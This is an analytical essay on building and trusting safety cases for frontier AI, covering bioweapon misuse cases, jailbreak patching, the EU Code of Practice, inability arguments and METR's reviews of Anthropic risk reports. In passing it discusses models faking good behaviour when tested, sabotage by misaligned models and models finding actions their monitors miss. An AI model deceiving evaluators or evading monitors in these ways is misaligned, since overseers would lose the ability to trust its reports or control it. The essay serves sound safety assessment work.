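The safety case by Clymer and colleagues still contains completeness claims. One is that the model can raise the risk above the threshold *only* by helping novices along one particular route. Another is that the test requests represent what such novices would ask. Both rest on expert judgment. If there are many routes to harm, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is especially easy to get help with, reasoning that users who can't get even that help probably can't get the rest. The case then needs a claim about which task is easiest instead of a complete list, and experts may get that wrong too.

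The case also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues gave two reasons to expect this: a model was unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, and models did not seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety tests. The second reason has weakened because newer models often recognize tests, but this doesn't affect the first.

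### One case or several?

Other writers would combine safety and security in different ways, which would change the bioweapon case in different places.

Qi and colleagues want every assessment to cover both safety and security, because people who concentrate on one tend to neglect the other. In a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models, they found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. They also warn against the opposite mistake of discarding a simple measure that still prevents accidents just because a determined attacker can bypass it. The developer should therefore keep the hazard list for users who aren't trying to evade safeguards.

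Qi and colleagues also separate whether a model's safeguards hold from how much harm would follow if they didn't. They argue that a broken safeguard is a security failure even if little harm follows, because later models will know more. They were responding to critics of jailbreak research, who had said that a model's instructions for building a bomb were too naive to be dangerous. A developer using this distinction would report on both questions.

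Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, distinguishes alignment, system safety and security in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Alignment concerns whether a model does what people intend, system safety concerns whether the whole system causes harm, and security concerns whether someone can subvert it. A model that follows its user's intentions is well aligned in one sense but very dangerous if the user wants a weapon, so evidence about alignment can't replace evidence about harm. Khlaaf also wants developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate before they assess its risks. Those conditions are difficult to define for a general-purpose chatbot, but easier for a claim about one kind of user and one kind of weapon.

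In their 2013 paper *Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe*, Robin Bloomfield, Kateryna Netkachova and Robert Stroud argue that a safety case should account for attackers. They took an ordinary safety case and asked how deliberate attacks would affect each part of it. This exposed risks the case had missed, such as tampering by suppliers and defenses that weaken as attackers become more capable.

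For the bioweapon claim, an engineer would start with the hazard-list version and look for ways someone could deliberately make each statement false. "The filter blocks 99.9 percent of test requests" fails if a user rewrites the requests. "The filter in use is the one that the testers examined" fails if an employee switches it off. This method builds on existing work, but it may miss a whole route to harm that the original case left out.

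Instead of starting with threats, William Young and Nancy Leveson, in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014), propose first listing the unacceptable losses, then the system states that could lead to them, and then the constraints that must hold whether the cause is an accident or an attack. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges by changing their speed, shows why this approach is appealing. A separate device that stops a centrifuge from spinning too fast works against any program that tries to speed it up, including ones nobody has thought of.

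The loss in the bioweapon case is an outbreak. One useful constraint is that no company sells dangerous genetic material without checking the order and the customer. That check can stop a novice whether the help came from this model, another company's model or a textbook. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, it lowers the chance of success in every row of the table. The list of losses is short, but engineers still have to find every way a constraint could fail. An AI developer also can't impose constraints on companies it doesn't control.

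*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) assigns different defenses to different sources of harm. To prevent misuse, it aims to keep dangerous abilities away from bad actors by protecting the weights, restricting access and monitoring use. To prevent harm from a model with bad aims of its own, it relies first on better training and oversight, then on monitoring and access limits. This division suits the bioweapon claim because the safety case needs separate attacker models for a novice and a misaligned model, even where it uses the same monitor for both.

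These proposals conflict less than their different vocabularies suggest. A developer could use Young and Leveson's method to find the losses, Clymer and colleagues' to measure the safeguards, and Bloomfield and colleagues' to look for ways someone could deliberately get around each statement. The proposals differ mainly in where they begin, and the starting point determines which omissions are most likely.

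### What the European code requires

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and combines both patterns.

Under the code, developers first compile a list of the large-scale risks that their model could pose, using information about that model and similar ones. Whatever their own list contains, they must also consider four risks:

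- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

For each risk they identify, developers work out scenarios, estimate the risk and compare it with criteria they have set in advance, allowing a margin for error. This is close to the safety pattern. The four compulsory risks protect against the most obvious omissions, but they don't make the list complete, because a developer can follow the whole procedure and still miss a fifth risk that nobody has recognized.

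To protect a model's weights, developers must state which attackers their defenses should withstand. These must include at least insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. Safeguards against misuse must also withstand deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks. The code therefore uses a list to decide what could go wrong and an attacker model to decide how strong some defenses must be.

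The code also limits how long an assessment stays valid. Developers must revise it when they have reason to think its justification no longer holds, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. These deadlines start when the developer learns of the model's involvement, so slow detection still delays the report.

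### When safety depends on what a model can't do

A developer needs no safeguards against misuse if the model can't help anyone cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this argument an inability safety case, and considers safeguards only when a model has dangerous abilities. The same reasoning can apply to a model with bad aims of its own, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its aims.

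METR relied on this reasoning when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as their best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think safeguards or alignment training justified the same confidence, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

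Their review was relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions.

The argument from limited abilities has the same form as a claim about a bounded attacker:

For every model with abilities below *K*, the chance that it causes a catastrophe is at most ε.

Here the model takes the attacker's place. The argument is strong because it covers bad aims and tricks nobody has imagined, just as a good cipher resists attacks nobody has listed. But a cipher's designers hope attackers will stay within the limit for decades, whereas AI developers are trying to push their own models past *K*.

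Suppose a catastrophe would require a model to carry out a secret project that takes a skilled person 1,000 hours, and today's best model can manage 50-hour projects. If that limit doubles every four months, the argument expires in about 17 months, or in about nine if the testers have underestimated the model by a factor of four.

Anthropic's assessments already show the argument weakening. In 2025 the company judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on the models' limited capabilities. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" by August 2026.

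The limit is also getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) concerns the danger that AI will greatly speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area were saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. A saturated test can show that a model has reached a certain level, but not how far above it the model is. A developer who needs to show that a model is still below *K* must then find a harder test or use less direct evidence.

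### Can a case like this be trusted?

A developer can mistake repeated patching for evidence that its safeguards work. Suppose it reports blocking 400 jailbreaks in a year as a success. If finding the 401st takes as much work as finding the first, the safeguards are no harder to evade than before. The tiger teams of the 1970s likewise kept breaking into systems after earlier flaws were repaired. Developers may also have a legal reason to keep patching. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American company that followed best practice could escape liability when users bypass its safeguards, while a company without safeguards might not.

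A safety case can guard against this by reporting how much effort it takes to find the next jailbreak and how long that jailbreak works. Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep searching after release, and let the developer train its defenses on the team's attacks only through the patching that real attackers would also face. Otherwise the safeguards could become very good at stopping those testers without getting better at stopping anyone else.

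The opposite danger is that the demands never stop growing, because, as Herley argued, no evidence can show that a defense was unnecessary. A numerical threshold gives the developer a place to stop. However, Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious estimates can cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly. If experts double each of six estimates to be safe and then multiply them, the result is 64 times their best guess. A better case would show both the best guess and the cautious figure. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, and no measurement can determine how many expected deaths are acceptable in exchange for a useful model.

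Recovery can't undo an outbreak, so the one-month response in Clymer and colleagues' example works only because novices need much longer than a month to succeed. The paper leaves faster kinds of harm as an open question.

The response also depends on whether the developer is willing to restrict a profitable product. Clymer and colleagues offer written policies as evidence that it will, but developers can change their policies. According to Mowshowitz, one critic of Anthropic complained that the latest version of its safety policy had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may be sensible for the company, but a safety case that assumes a shutdown within a month needs a firmer commitment, preferably one an outsider can enforce.

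The most serious difficulty is a model more capable than the people assessing it. The bioweapon case avoids this because professional testers can be better than novices at evading safeguards, so if the testers need 60 days, most novices should need at least as long. This comparison can fail if novices have AI tools that search for jailbreaks and the testers don't. For a model with bad aims of its own, the testers would have to find strategies at least as good as the model's.

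Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the problem. Its argument about misalignment includes the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient", which amounts to claiming a complete list of the ways a model could cause harm. The report also lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. If they do, threat modeling that was sufficient for one model may not be for the next, and the assessors may not be able to tell.

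Assessors don't always have to be more capable than what they assess. A proof checker, or a payment limit enforced by ordinary software, works however capable the model is, as long as the model can't change it. Developers can also try to show that monitoring and restrictions would prevent a catastrophe even if a model were trying to cause one. But the assessors have to know which properties to prove and which actions to restrict, and a much more capable model may find a harmful action that they didn't recognize as harmful.
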